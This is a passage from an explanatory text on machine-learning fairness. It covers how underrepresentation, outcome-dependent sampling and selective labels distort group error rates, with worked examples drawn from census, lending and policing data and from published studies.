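Chen and colleagues estimated the effect of unlimited data by fitting a curve of the form αn^(−β) + δ to each group's errors, where n is the number of records and δ is the error that remains however large n gets. With the full dataset, the gap between the groups was about 6 points for missed high earners and 8 points for false positives. By this estimate, unlimited data would reduce the first gap to about 4 points and leave the second at about 8. More records from the same source would therefore help a little with the first and probably not at all with the second.

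Part of the remaining difference may be noise. One estimation method, which compares each person with their nearest neighbours in the data, put the lowest achievable error rate between 10 and 19 percent for men and between 4 and 7 percent for women. Another method put it below 4 percent for men, which contradicts the first, so the exact figures aren't reliable. But each method found that men's incomes are harder to predict in this dataset.

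The model missed high-earning women more often than high-earning men, and the gap was larger in executive and managerial jobs. In those jobs it missed 41.2 percent of high-earning women and 15.7 percent of high-earning men, compared with 54.3 and 46.1 percent in other occupations. Chen and colleagues suggest that the inputs explain men's managerial salaries better than women's, and that finer job categories might help. The couple-income label may also be responsible, because it makes marriage a strong clue to a high income, and unmarried women with high managerial salaries lack that clue.

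A small group doesn't always get the worst predictions. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, Hispanic patients had the lowest error of five ethnic groups, though they made up only 3.4 percent of the sample and white patients made up 70.8 percent. For book reviews, by contrast, the results suggested that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented gender could eliminate the gap in error between books by men and books by women.

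### A group's own records and everyone else's

Training separate models for men and women would keep men's data from dominating the predictions of women's incomes. Chen and colleagues tried this in preliminary tests, but error rates rose for both sexes because each model had less data. Much of what a model learns about age or schooling from one sex also applies to the other.

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe this with a formula that counts a group's own records, n_g, separately from the total, n:

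error of group g ≈ σ_g² × n_g^(−p) + τ_g² × n^(−q) + δ_g

Only the group's own records can reduce the σ term, while records from any group can reduce the τ term. The exponents p and q set how quickly each term shrinks as records are added, and δ_g is the part that remains no matter how many are added. If each group has its own model, τ is zero. If group membership makes no difference to the outcome and the model reflects that, σ is zero.

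In most cases, groups share some patterns but not all. Suppose income depends on 20 inputs in the same way for both sexes, except that women earn a fixed amount less. Everyone's records help estimate the effects of the inputs, but only women's records help estimate the women's starting level. Rolf and colleagues show that the expected squared error for women is then roughly the noise times 1 + 1/n_g, plus a term of order d/n, where n_g is the number of women's records, n is the total number of records and d is the number of inputs. With 100 women among 10,000 records, estimating the women's starting level adds about 1 percent to the error, and estimating the shared effects adds about 0.2 percent.

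The formula also tells us how to divide a fixed number of records between groups. If group g makes up a fraction γ_g of the population and α_g of the sample, only the σ terms depend on the division, and the quantity to minimize is the sum of γ_g × σ_g² × (α_g × n)^(−p) over the groups. At the minimum, moving one record from one group to another must gain nothing. Setting the derivatives equal gives

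best α_g is proportional to (γ_g × σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

Take a minority that is 10 percent of the population, with σ the same in both groups and p equal to 1. The best shares are in the ratio √0.1 to √0.9, or 1 to 3, so the minority should be 25 percent of the sample. The table gives the part of the error that depends on the division, in units of σ²/n:

| Minority's share of the sample | Minority | Majority | Population average |
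|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1.11 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 4 | 1.33 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

Even if only average accuracy matters, the best sample here overrepresents the minority, because the 500th minority record improves the model more than the 5,000th majority record. An equal split does no worse on average than a representative sample and is five times better for the minority. Rolf and colleagues prove that, when σ is the same for every group, any group with no more than an equal share of the population should get at least its population share of the sample. A minority that is easier to predict needs fewer records, but in this example its σ² would have to be nine times smaller before its best share fell to 10 percent.

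### The formula on census data

Rolf and colleagues tested this on the Adult data with a random forest. They left out sex and the entries for "husband" and "wife", fixed the training set at 10,771 records, and varied women's share from 0 to 100 percent. Average accuracy hardly changed across the middle of that range.

They also varied the total and fitted the formula with separate exponents for each sex. For women, the fitted exponent on their own records was 0.018, which means that the σ term barely falls as women are added. With 10,000 records in total, the fitted curve gives women an error rate of about 6.9 percent if 5,000 of the records are women's and 7.5 percent if only 50 are. The same change in the number of men raises men's error rate from about 17.6 to 19.4 percent. (These calculations treat the published values of σ and τ as already squared, since squaring them again would give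 women an error rate below 1 percent.)

This agrees with the experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, where removing women from the Adult training data increased the gap only slightly. But an error rate can hide harm to women in this dataset. If the extra 0.6 points of error all come from missed high earners, women's true positive rate falls by about 5 points.

The fitted numbers are also uncertain. When an exponent is nearly zero, the σ term is almost constant and can't be distinguished from the floor using the data. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading the estimates literally, and another of their experiments shows why. They used small pilot samples of book reviews to choose the best mix of genres for a larger sample. The recommended mix lowered the error of the worse-off genre on average, but for a new sample of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share of history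 books ranged from almost zero to 82 percent across ten pilot samples.

More data from other people can even make predictions worse, which the formula doesn't allow for. Rolf and colleagues trained a model to recognise skin cancer on 16,965 images, 7,401 of them from one study that contained only harmless lesions. Leaving that study out improved the model's predictions on images from the other studies.

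### Why a group's share sometimes makes no difference

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, asked why results vary so much. They replaced the curves of Rolf and colleagues with straight lines because they found that small changes in the data produced very different curves. They worked with images and text instead of census records. In each experiment, they started from a trained model and trained it further on 11 datasets of equal size, in which one group's share ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

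A model that read chest X-rays was equally accurate for old patients whether its additional training included only old patients or none. But a model for skin lesions was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from one source when the additional training left that source out. None of the usual explanations consistently predicted which groups would benefit from a larger share: being rare in the original training data, having poor predictions to begin with, or having an unusual base rate.

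A better predictor was how differently the model represented the groups internally. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers before making a prediction. Alloula and colleagues measured how far these lists differed between groups among cases with the same outcome. The more they differed, the more the model's accuracy on a group depended on that group's share of the training data. In one test, a model that had to tell odd digits from even ones still performed well when a colour was missing from the additional training, but not when digits were missing.

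They also proved that if the distance between the groups' representations is at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, then changing the groups' shares can change one group's accuracy by at most 2ε more than it changes overall accuracy. This limit is loose (34 percentage points for the digits, where the distance was 0.17), so the experimental results are stronger evidence than the theorem. In medical imaging models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by type of image raised accuracy by 2 or 3 points.

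*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in theory for simpler models, which make linear predictions with one set of coefficients for two groups. If the estimated effect of an extra weekly working hour is wrong by $100 a year, the prediction is off by $1,000 for someone whose hours are 10 from the average and by $2,000 for someone whose hours are 20 from it. The extra error is therefore larger for the group with more unusual inputs, which may not be the group with fewer records. If the inputs vary in the same way in both groups, the expected extra error is the same for both, however unequal their numbers.

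Training a model on two groups together can produce a larger gap between them than training on each separately, even when the groups are the same size. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) shows this for a related kind of linear model. Stopping the training early or penalizing large coefficients more can reduce the effect.

### One threshold for two groups

A shared rule can do harm even with unlimited data and no noise. Suppose each person has one input x, spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. Members of group A have the positive outcome if x is above 0.5, and members of group B if x is above 0.3. The model must use a single threshold t for everyone.

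If t is between 0.3 and 0.5, the model wrongly gives a positive prediction to the members of A between t and 0.5, and misses the members of B between 0.3 and t. With a fraction w of the sample in group A, the error rate is

w × (0.5 − t) + (1 − w) × (t − 0.3)

Between 0.3 and 0.5, raising t by 0.01 removes 0.01 × w of the errors from group A and adds 0.01 × (1 − w) to group B, where w is A's share of the sample. If A is the majority, the total error falls until t reaches 0.5. Above 0.5, both groups do worse, so the best threshold is exactly 0.5, whether A is 51 or 99 percent of the sample. At that threshold, group A has no errors, but the model wrongly classifies everyone in group B between 0.3 and 0.5 as negative, which is 0.2 out of 0.7, or 2 in 7 of the group's positives.

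The model satisfies demographic parity, since half of each group gets a positive prediction, but it fails equal opportunity, because the true positive rate is 100 percent in group A and 71 percent in group B.

Whether sampling bias is to blame depends on the population. If B is 40 percent of the population and 10 percent of the sample, the threshold is 0.5 either way, and a representative sample would have changed nothing. If B is 60 percent of the population but 40 percent of the sample, the biased sample has moved the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 and caused all of B's losses. (With a representative sample, A would bear the errors instead, and 40 percent of its negatives would get a positive prediction.)

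Real models seldom jump like this, partly because many of them estimate probabilities. Between 0.3 and 0.5, every member of B is positive and no member of A is, so a flexible model without group membership as an input gives everyone in that range a score equal to B's share of the sample. If B is 40 percent of the population but 20 percent of the sample, the score is 0.2 when it should be 0.4. This error doesn't change any decisions at a cutoff of 0.5, but a lender who approves anyone above 0.35 would reject these people instead of approving them.

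### Group membership and proxies

If the model can use group membership, it sets the threshold at 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B and makes no mistakes. B's share of the sample then doesn't matter, as long as the sample includes enough members of B to locate their threshold.

A strong proxy does almost as well. Suppose another input, such as postcode, indicates the right group for 90 percent of people in each group, and that B is 20 percent of the population. Postcodes then indicate B for 26 percent of the population, made up of 18 percent who are in B and 8 percent who are in A. Most of these people are in B, so the model sets a threshold of 0.3 for their postcodes. Only the tenth of B with a misleading postcode still faces the higher threshold, so B loses about 3 percent of its positives instead of 29 percent.

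Now suppose B is only 5 percent of the sample. People whose postcode indicates B then include 4.5 percent of the sample who are in B and 9.5 percent who are in A. The best threshold for them is again 0.5, so the model ignores the postcode and misses 2 in 7 of B's positives. In general, the proxy helps only if its accuracy exceeds A's share of the sample. Underrepresentation can therefore do a lot of harm by making a useful proxy look useless, even when B was already a minority.

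*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) proves a more general version. One shared model can reach the lowest possible error for every group at once if the outcome doesn't depend on group among people with the same inputs. The model can also come close if the inputs reveal group membership almost perfectly. The first condition helps explain a result in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, where randomly removing members of one group from synthetic data did not alone create disparities.

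The Adult data seem to be near that first condition. Rolf and colleagues found that adding the sex, husband and wife columns made little difference to accuracy when the sexes were about equally represented. When one sex was rare, adding them made predictions worse, since the model had few records to learn that sex's specific patterns from. According to their fitted curves, cutting the number of women from 5,000 to 50 raises women's error rate by about 1.0 point with these columns and 0.6 without them. Using group membership removes the harm from applying one rule to both groups, but it makes accuracy for each group depend more on how many records that group has.

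### When the model may not use group membership

Using a separate model or threshold for each group requires knowing a person's group when making the prediction. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) points out that this can be undesirable or illegal in important applications. It adds that separate models can't handle overlapping groups, and that a small group's model can't benefit from related data about other groups.

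A ban on using the protected attribute does not necessarily protect the minority. In the example with thresholds, the ban makes the model miss 2 in 7 of B's positives. If a positive prediction leads to a loan or a job interview, members of B would be better off if the model knew their group. The ban can also help B. If members of B had the positive outcome only above 0.7, a shared threshold of 0.5 would give 2 in 7 of B's negatives a positive prediction, while a model that knew their group would give them a negative one. Similarly, if an employer underpays women, a model that knows an employee's sex may predict her income more accurately and still leave her worse off if a bank uses it to set her credit limit.

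Banning a model from using group membership has less effect if its other inputs reveal the group, because the model can then behave almost as if it had the forbidden column. For example, deleting sex from the Adult data while keeping "husband" and "wife" does little to hide the sex of married people. Making the ban work would require removing these proxies too, which would bring back the problem of using one shared rule for all groups.

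One option is to collect information about why the groups differ. For example, x might be a test score, and members of B who score 0.4 might do well because many of them took the test in a second language, which lowered their scores. Knowing which language each person speaks at home would let the model treat people with the same background alike, whatever their group. This input may also be a proxy for membership in B, so it can be hard to tell whether a given rule permits it, but there is a reason to use it besides guessing who belongs to B.

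Another option is to use group membership only during training. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) describes methods that do this to minimize the error rate of the worst-off group. In the example, such a method would choose a threshold of 0.4, at which both groups have an error rate of 10 percent. The model then misclassifies 1 in 7 of B's positives and 1 in 5 of A's negatives. If A is 80 percent of the population, the overall error rate rises from 4 to 10 percent. Whether that is worth it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is for the people affected.

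### Sample size bias and underrepresentation bias

A group's count and its share of the sample affect predictions differently. A sample with 100 women among 1,000 people and one with 10,000 women among 100,000 have the same share of women, but only the larger one supports precise estimates for them. A sample with 1,000 women among 2,000 people and one with 1,000 among 20,000 have the same count, but in the second, a rule shared by men and women is much more likely to fit men. Only the count matters when each group has its own model, while only the share matters in the example with one threshold and unlimited data.

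Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*, define one measure for each. Both start from the gap between two groups in some rate, such as the true positive rate:

sample size bias = gap with m records − gap with unlimited records

underrepresentation bias = gap with m₀ and m₁ records from the two groups − gap with the same total, divided as in the population

Sample size bias differs from sampling bias in the sense of unequal chances of inclusion, because even a small random sample has it. For the Adult data, Chen and colleagues estimate that the gap in miss rates is 6 points now and would be 4 with unlimited records, which implies a sample size bias of about 2 points. Since unlimited records don't exist, in practice the comparison is with the largest training set available.

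Underrepresentation bias measures the gap caused by a skewed sample, apart from any gap that would exist anyway. In the example with one threshold, if B is 40 percent of the population and 10 percent of the sample, the gap in true positive rates is 29 points whether the data has the sample's proportions or the population's, so the underrepresentation bias is zero. If B is 60 percent of the population and 40 percent of the sample, data with the population's proportions would have produced no gap, so the underrepresentation bias is the full 29 points.

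Zhioua and colleagues altered the Adult data so that 90 percent of men and 10 percent of women had the positive outcome, then trained models on samples of increasing size. The gaps were mostly smaller with fewer records, because the models hadn't yet learned to rely on sex. This looks like the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found, but they left out the sex column and used the original labels, which differ much less between men and women. A small gap in a model trained on little data may just mean the model hasn't learned much.

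The definitions are less clear about variance. Strictly, they apply to the main prediction, which averages over many training sets and so removes most of the effect of an unlucky sample. In the experiments, however, Zhioua and colleagues averaged the gaps from 30 separate models. An earlier version of the work, *Shedding Light on Underrepresentation and Sampling Bias in Machine Learning* (Zhioua and Binkytė, 2023), also defines both measures for a single training set and splits them into bias and variance. When Zhioua and Binkytė predicted law students' grades from fewer than 20 records, the variance was large enough to reverse which sex appeared disadvantaged.

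Underrepresentation bias also doesn't isolate the effect of a group's share, because it holds the total number of records fixed. If women go from 31 percent of 1,000 records to 1 percent, their number falls from 310 to 10, and in the Adult data about one of those 10 would have the high-income label. If a model then does badly for women, the cause may be their small number rather than their small share. In a sample of a million people, a 1 percent share would still include 10,000 women. To measure the effect of share alone, a researcher would have to keep the number of women constant and add men.

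## When a person's outcome affects whether they are sampled

When high earners are less likely to be sampled than similar low earners, a model trained on the sample underestimates people's chances of having a high income. The inclusion formula gives the exact size of the error.

Suppose that, within one group, each person with the positive outcome enters the sample with probability s₁ and each person with the negative outcome enters with probability s₀. Take the members of the group who share some inputs x, and let p be the true fraction of them who have the positive outcome. In the sample, the number of positives among them is proportional to p × s₁ and the number of negatives to (1 − p) × s₀. Dividing one by the other gives

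learned odds = [p / (1 − p)] × (s₁ / s₀)

The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a chance of 60 percent means odds of 1.5. The true odds are p/(1 − p), and sampling multiplies them by s₁/s₀ for everyone in the group.

The error depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A survey that reaches 90 percent of low earners and 30 percent of high earners causes the same error as one that reaches 9 percent and 3 percent. If the probabilities are equal, the odds are right, and the only possible problem is that the group is underrepresented. If the probabilities vary with the inputs, the formula still holds for each x, but the ratio differs for different kinds of people.

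The number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so more data from the same source won't remove the error. Suppose the true chance for women with certain inputs is 60 percent and the ratio is one-third. A sample of 100 such women gives an estimate of about 33 percent, with a margin of error of 9 points. A sample of 10,000 also gives about 33 percent, with a margin of 1 point.

### Losing two-thirds of the high-earning women

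In the complete records of the Adult dataset, 11.4 percent of women have the high-income label. Suppose we drop two in three of these women and keep everyone else. Out of every 1,000 women, 38 of the 114 with the label remain, alongside 886 low earners. The base rate for women falls to 38/924, or 4.1 percent. Women's share of the records falls only from 32.5 to 30.8 percent, so someone who checked only whether the sample had enough women would probably not notice the problem.

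The table shows what a model would learn about individual women if it used sex as an input and were flexible enough to fit the sample. The last column shows the opposite distortion, in which high earners are three times as likely as low earners to be sampled.

| True chance of high income | Learned chance, s₁/s₀ = 1/3 | Learned chance, s₁/s₀ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6% | 25% |
| 25% | 10% | 50% |
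| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 60% | 33% | 82% |
| 75% | 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 75% | 96% |

A classifier that predicts the more likely outcome makes a positive prediction only when the learned odds are above 1. With a ratio of one-third, the true odds must be above 3, so women get a positive prediction only if their true chance exceeds 75 percent. The cutoff for men is still 50 percent.

The learned chances rank women correctly relative to each other but not relative to men. A woman whose true chance is 60 percent gets a learned chance of 33 percent, so she ranks below a man whose true chance is 40 percent.

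Leaving out the sex column spreads the error to men. Suppose 100 men and 100 women share the same inputs, and 60 of each are high earners. After the deletion, the sample has 60 high-earning men, 20 high-earning women and 80 low earners, so the model gives everyone a score of 50 percent. The women's scores are closer to the true rate of 60 percent than they would be with the column, but the men's scores are now too low as well.

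To see the effect on accuracy, suppose that 1,000 women fall into three kinds:

| True chance of high income | Women | High earners | High earners left in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 880 | 36 | 12 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| 90% | 20 | 18 | 6 |

A model with the correct probabilities predicts high income for the 120 women in the last two rows and identifies 78 of the 114 high earners, a true positive rate of 68 percent. A model trained on the reduced sample predicts high income for only the 20 women in the last row and identifies 18 high earners, a rate of 16 percent. Its accuracy is only slightly lower, at 90.2 percent against 92.2. On test records missing the same two-thirds of high earners, its accuracy is higher, at 96.3 percent against 94.2, so anyone who used those records to choose between the models would pick the worse one.

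A loss on this scale may already have happened in the Adult file. Suppose its income filter removed about 13,000 wives, and 48 percent of them would have had the high-income label, the same share as among the wives who remain. Then the file kept about 22 percent of the women with the label and 68 percent of those without it. The first rate is again about one-third of the second, and a model without marital status as an input would face this distortion on average.

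### Closer monitoring of one group

The same formula applies when a group's positives are too common in the data. *Conscientious Classification* (d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta, 2019) describes managers who watch one group of employees more closely out of prejudice. Suppose 10 percent of workers in every group are often late, but in the watched group a late worker is three times as likely as a punctual one to be recorded in the company's file. The true odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 3, so 25 percent of the recorded workers in that group are often late. A model trained on the file would learn that members of the group are unreliable.

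More attention doesn't have to distort the rate. If managers recorded the watched group's punctual days as carefully as its late ones, the group would have more records and the right rate. The trouble is that an incident creates a record and an uneventful day usually doesn't. (If the file covers every worker and counts lateness that nobody noticed as punctuality, the less-watched groups have wrong labels, and the problem is label bias.)

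Police data can have this problem too. Police usually learn of violent crimes because someone calls them, but they record offences such as loitering mostly where officers are already on patrol. D'Alessandro and colleagues warn that a model trained on such records can send officers back to the same places, which produces more records there. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal numbers of minor offences, but one gets three-quarters of the patrols and so three-quarters of the recorded offences. A model that assigns patrols in proportion to recorded offences will keep sending three-quarters of the patrols there, however many years of data it has.

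### When a model rejects a whole group

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, analyse a simple model in which losing positive examples from the training data can make a classifier reject everyone in a group. The population consists of an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group B, with a fraction r in B. Each group has its own Bayes-optimal rule, which predicts a positive outcome for a fraction p of the group. For everyone, the true outcome differs from the rule's prediction with probability η. Both groups therefore have the same base rate, p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η. The training sample keeps all of group A and all the negatives from group B, but keeps each positive from B only with probability β.

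Consider the members of B to whom the optimal rule gives a positive prediction. A fraction 1 − η of them are truly positive and η are negative. After the deletion, positives and negatives are in the ratio (1 − η)β to η. If

(1 − η) × β < η

most of the people left in this part of the sample are negative. Negatives were already the majority in the rest of group B, so the classifier with the fewest errors on the sample rejects all of B.

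Suppose η and β are both one-third, p is one-half and B has 900 members. The optimal rule gives 450 of them a positive prediction. Of these, 300 are positive, and 100 of those remain in the sample along with all 150 negatives. In the other half of the group, 50 positives and 300 negatives remain. Rejecting everyone is wrong for 150 of the 600 people in the sample, while the optimal rule is wrong for 200. In the population, however, rejecting everyone is wrong half the time and the optimal rule a third of the time.

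Whether the classifier rejects all of B depends on how predictable people are. With η at 10 percent, β has to fall below one-ninth before this happens. If η is zero, it never happens, because no negatives are mixed in with the positives. B's share of the population, r, does not affect an unconstrained learner with a separate rule for each group, so a majority group can be harmed in this way too.

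In the general version, the sample keeps negatives from B with probability β_NEG and positives with β_POS, and a fraction ν of the remaining positives carry a negative label. The classifier then rejects all of B when

(1 − η) × β_POS × (1 − 2ν) < η × β_NEG

Without label errors, only the ratio of the two β values matters, as in the odds formula. Losing enough negatives instead makes the classifier accept everyone in B. Blum and Stangl also prove that requiring equal opportunity during training can correct the classifier under certain conditions.

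Real data probably won't produce such a sudden collapse. The collapse is sudden in this model because everyone with a positive prediction has the same chance of being positive. When chances vary, as in the census example, people lose their positive predictions gradually, starting with those whose true chance is just above 50 percent. The assumption of equal base rates is also strong, and the recorded rates in the Adult file don't meet it.

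### Detecting the bias from a model's predictions

The distortion may affect only part of a group, such as white women, which makes it harder to find. Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, study this case under the name differential sampling bias. For everyone in the affected subgroup, the training data multiply the odds of the outcome by a factor Δ greater than 1, which is s₁/s₀ in the notation above. (If a group's positives are too rare, one can treat the negative outcome as the positive one.)

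Under three assumptions, the model's predictions for the subgroup converge to the distorted chances as the training set grows, so they have the full bias. The assumptions are that the model would learn the exact chance of each outcome in the training data if it had unlimited records, that those records include every kind of person it will be used on, and that no outcome is certain.

To find the affected people, they use an existing method called Bias Scan, which compares predictions with actual outcomes on unbiased test data. For each subgroup, it looks for the factor q that makes the predicted odds fit the outcomes best. The score of the subgroup is

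score = Σ y × log q − Σ log(1 − p + q × p)

where p is the predicted chance for each person and y is 1 if the person has the outcome and 0 if not. The scan searches the subgroups that people can form by combining characteristics, such as women under 25 with no earlier offences, and reports the one with the highest score.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 people a 75 percent chance of an outcome, but only 50 of them have it. The best q is one-third, which lowers each person's chance to 50 percent. The score is 14.4, which means the outcomes are about 1.8 million times more probable under the corrected odds than under the model's.

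A score of 14.4 still might not be enough, because a search over many subgroups will produce some high scores by chance. Ravishankar and colleagues derive a threshold that depends on the number of different combinations of inputs in the test data. With 100 combinations and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the threshold is about 29, so detecting this bias would take about 200 such people. The score grows with the number of people tested while the threshold stays the same, so with enough test data the scan detects any Δ above 1.

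They tested this on the records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, that ProPublica had collected for its investigation of COMPAS. They oversampled women who reoffended, by factors of up to 10, and trained a random forest and a logistic regression on the resulting data. Both models passed on nearly as much bias as the theory predicts, and the scan found the right group once the oversampling factor was large enough.

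When they oversampled only white women who reoffended, the logistic regression couldn't represent a distortion that affected only white women, because it had one coefficient for being a woman and another for being white. Instead, it learned a smaller bias against all women and another against all white people. The group that the scan found overlapped poorly with the true one, scoring about 0.4 out of 1. Adding a coefficient for white women fixed this. A simple model can therefore reduce the bias against people whose data are distorted, but it spreads some of that bias to people whose data are fine, such as Black women and white men here.

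Ravishankar and colleagues also analysed 760,489 stops that New York police made between 2008 and 2012 because they suspected someone of carrying a weapon. If officers had made only the stops with at least a 10 percent estimated chance of finding a weapon, they would have made 4.8 percent of the stops and found 46 percent of the weapons. In the subgroup with the highest score, the odds that a stopped person was Black were about 2.7 times as high in the full data as in those stops. The comparison probably understates the distortion, since the police also chose which neighbourhoods to patrol.

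The scan's main weakness is that it needs unbiased test data. If the test records come from the same biased source as the training records, the predictions match the outcomes and the scan finds nothing. Anyone with a large unbiased sample could also train on it, so the scan is probably most useful for auditing someone else's model, or when the unbiased sample is big enough for testing but too small for training.

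### Outcomes that depend on an earlier decision

A court learns whether defendants flee only if it releases them, just as the bank sees repayment only on the loans it granted. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, a term that *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) traces to Lakkaraju and colleagues. D'Alessandro and colleagues note that a company can find out that it hired a bad candidate but never that it turned away a good one.

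According to *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), a model that is Bayes-optimal for such records is also Bayes-optimal for the full population if its inputs account for every connection between selection and the outcome.

A loan officer's unrecorded impressions can break this condition, and the odds formula gives the resulting change in scores. Suppose 60 percent of applicants with identical forms would repay, and the officer approves 80 percent of those who would repay and 40 percent of those who wouldn't. The ratio s₁/s₀ is 2, so the odds of repayment rise from 1.5 to 3 and the model learns a 75 percent chance. If the officer is stricter with women, approving 40 percent of those who would repay and 10 percent of those who wouldn't, the ratio for women is 4 and the model learns 86 percent. Past discrimination can thus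 make a group look better in the data than it is, because its members had to meet a stricter standard to be approved.

### Fairness adjustments that fail in the full population

Kallus and Zhou (2018) show in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that a model can remain unfair even if its scores are right. They consider Hardt and colleagues' adjustment, which gives each group its own threshold so that true positive rates are equal. Thresholds that equalize these rates among approved applicants may not equalize them among all applicants.

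Suppose groups A and B have equally many creditworthy applicants at each of five scores, and that the bank used to approve nearly everyone from A but was much stricter with B:

| Score | Creditworthy applicants in each group | Approved from A | Approved from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

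If a new model accepts everyone with a score of at least 0.6, it accepts 80 percent of the creditworthy applicants in each group and satisfies equal opportunity. But the bank has outcomes only for the people it approved. Among the creditworthy people it approved, the model accepts 400 of 500 in group A, or 80 percent, and 240 of 250 in group B, or 96 percent, so it seems to favour B. To make the rates equal, the bank raises B's threshold to 0.8, which gives 200 of 250, or 80 percent. Among all creditworthy applicants, A's rate is still 80 percent but B's has fallen from 80 to 40 percent, so the model no longer satisfies equal opportunity.

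Kallus and Zhou express the remaining gap using one quantity for each group: the share of positives missed among approved people minus the share missed in the full population. In the example, this is zero for A and 20 − 60 = −40 points for B. After the adjustment, the gap in true positive rates is A's value minus B's, or 40 points. Kallus and Zhou call the cause a disparate benefit of the doubt, since the bank had given weaker applicants from A a chance that it denied to similar applicants from B. B can also end up worse off if the bank was selective with both groups but more so with B.

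This failure differs from the one the odds formula describes. If selection depends only on group and outcome, the learned scores are wrong, but a rule's true positive rate is the same in the sample as in the population. If selection depends on the inputs, the scores are right, but the true positive rates can be wrong. Kallus and Zhou prove that neither problem arises when selection depends on group alone. When selection depends on both the inputs and the outcome, as with the loan officer's impressions, both problems can occur together.

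They illustrate the problem using data on New York's police stops. They trained a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon and adjusted it so that, among people who were stopped, it would wrongly target 11 percent of innocent people in every racial group. Then they reweighted the data to match the city's population by precinct and race. The estimated share of innocent people targeted was still 11 percent for white people, but it rose to 14 percent for Black people, 15 percent for Black Hispanic people and 20 percent for white Hispanic people. A stricter adjustment for equalized odds narrowed the range to 15 to 22 percent, and white people still had the lowest rate.

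These figures depend on the strong assumption that stopped and unstopped people of the same race in the same precinct are alike in the model's other inputs and in their chance of carrying a weapon. Those inputs include the reasons for suspicion, which officers recorded only for people they stopped. The direction of the result is plausible, but the exact percentages are less certain.

Which group is disadvantaged also depends on the selection rule. In an experiment with credit-card customers, Kallus and Zhou removed the 10% with the lowest incomes, and the adjusted models disadvantaged younger customers over a range of thresholds. When they instead removed the 10% with the lowest income per dependent, the disadvantage shifted to older customers.

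### Filling in the missing outcomes

Checking fairness only among the people a model accepts can be meaningless. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points out that the gap in true positive rates between groups is then always zero, because everyone in the calculation got a positive decision.

A lender can instead use a second model to predict whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues show how errors in those predictions affect the measured gap. For the difference between two groups in the share of creditworthy people,

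measured gap = true gap + (r₁ × ε₁ − r₀ × ε₀)

where r is a group's rejection rate and ε is the average amount by which the predictions overstate repayment among its rejected members. Suppose 70 percent of men and 60 percent of women would repay, the lender rejects 30 percent of the men and 60 percent of the women, and the predictions are 10 points too high for both. The measured rates are 73 and 66 percent, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7 although the predictions are equally wrong for men and women.

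If the measured gap and the error term are each at most 2.5 points, the true gap is at most 5 points. The error term is hard to check because it concerns people whose outcomes nobody has seen. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from applicants whom earlier versions of the lending policy accepted, giving more weight to those who resemble the people the current one rejects. In partly simulated tests, their method did about as well on fairness and performance as one with access to every outcome. But they assume that decisions depend only on recorded inputs, so the method doesn't correct for a loan officer's private impressions when these affect who gets a loan.

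### Bounds when the selection rule is unknown

Without that assumption, the data give only a range for the share of applicants who are creditworthy. Suppose 100 people submit identical applications, a bank approves 60 of them, and 45 of those repay. The 40 rejected applicants might all have repaid or all defaulted, so the true share is between 45 and 85 percent.

A modest assumption can narrow this a lot. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) recommends limiting how much selected and unselected people with the same inputs may differ, and reporting the range of results the limit allows. In the example, 75 percent of the approved applicants repaid. If the rejected applicants would have repaid at least half as often as the approved ones, but no more often, then between 60 and 75 percent of all applicants would repay. In the odds formula,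 this assumption means that s₁/s₀ is between 1 and 2. Analysts can't confirm such a limit from the data, so they have to base it on knowledge of how the bank makes decisions.

Even a wide range is sometimes enough to choose between two rules. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) make no assumption about what past decisions depended on, and ask whether some new rule must be better than the current one. Wherever an outcome is missing, they assume the current rule's decision is correct. This assumption is the least favorable to a new rule, so a new rule that is still more accurate under it is more accurate whatever the missing outcomes are.

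For example, suppose the current rule rejected 100 applicants of a certain kind, but loan officers overrode it for 70 of them, and 60 of those repaid. A new rule that approves all 100 does worst if the other 30 would have defaulted. Even then, approving is wrong for 40 people and rejecting is wrong for 60, so the new rule is better. If only 45 of the 70 had repaid, approving could be wrong for as many as 55 people and rejecting for as few as 45, so the data wouldn't show which rule is better.

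Liu, Molinari and Velez extend this reasoning to two groups. When the data show that the current rule can't be the best available compromise, they can construct a single new rule that, whatever the missing outcomes are, is more accurate for both groups and doesn't widen the gap in positive decisions between them. The method requires observed outcomes of both types for every kind of person, so a bank that has never lent to people with very low scores couldn't use it for them.

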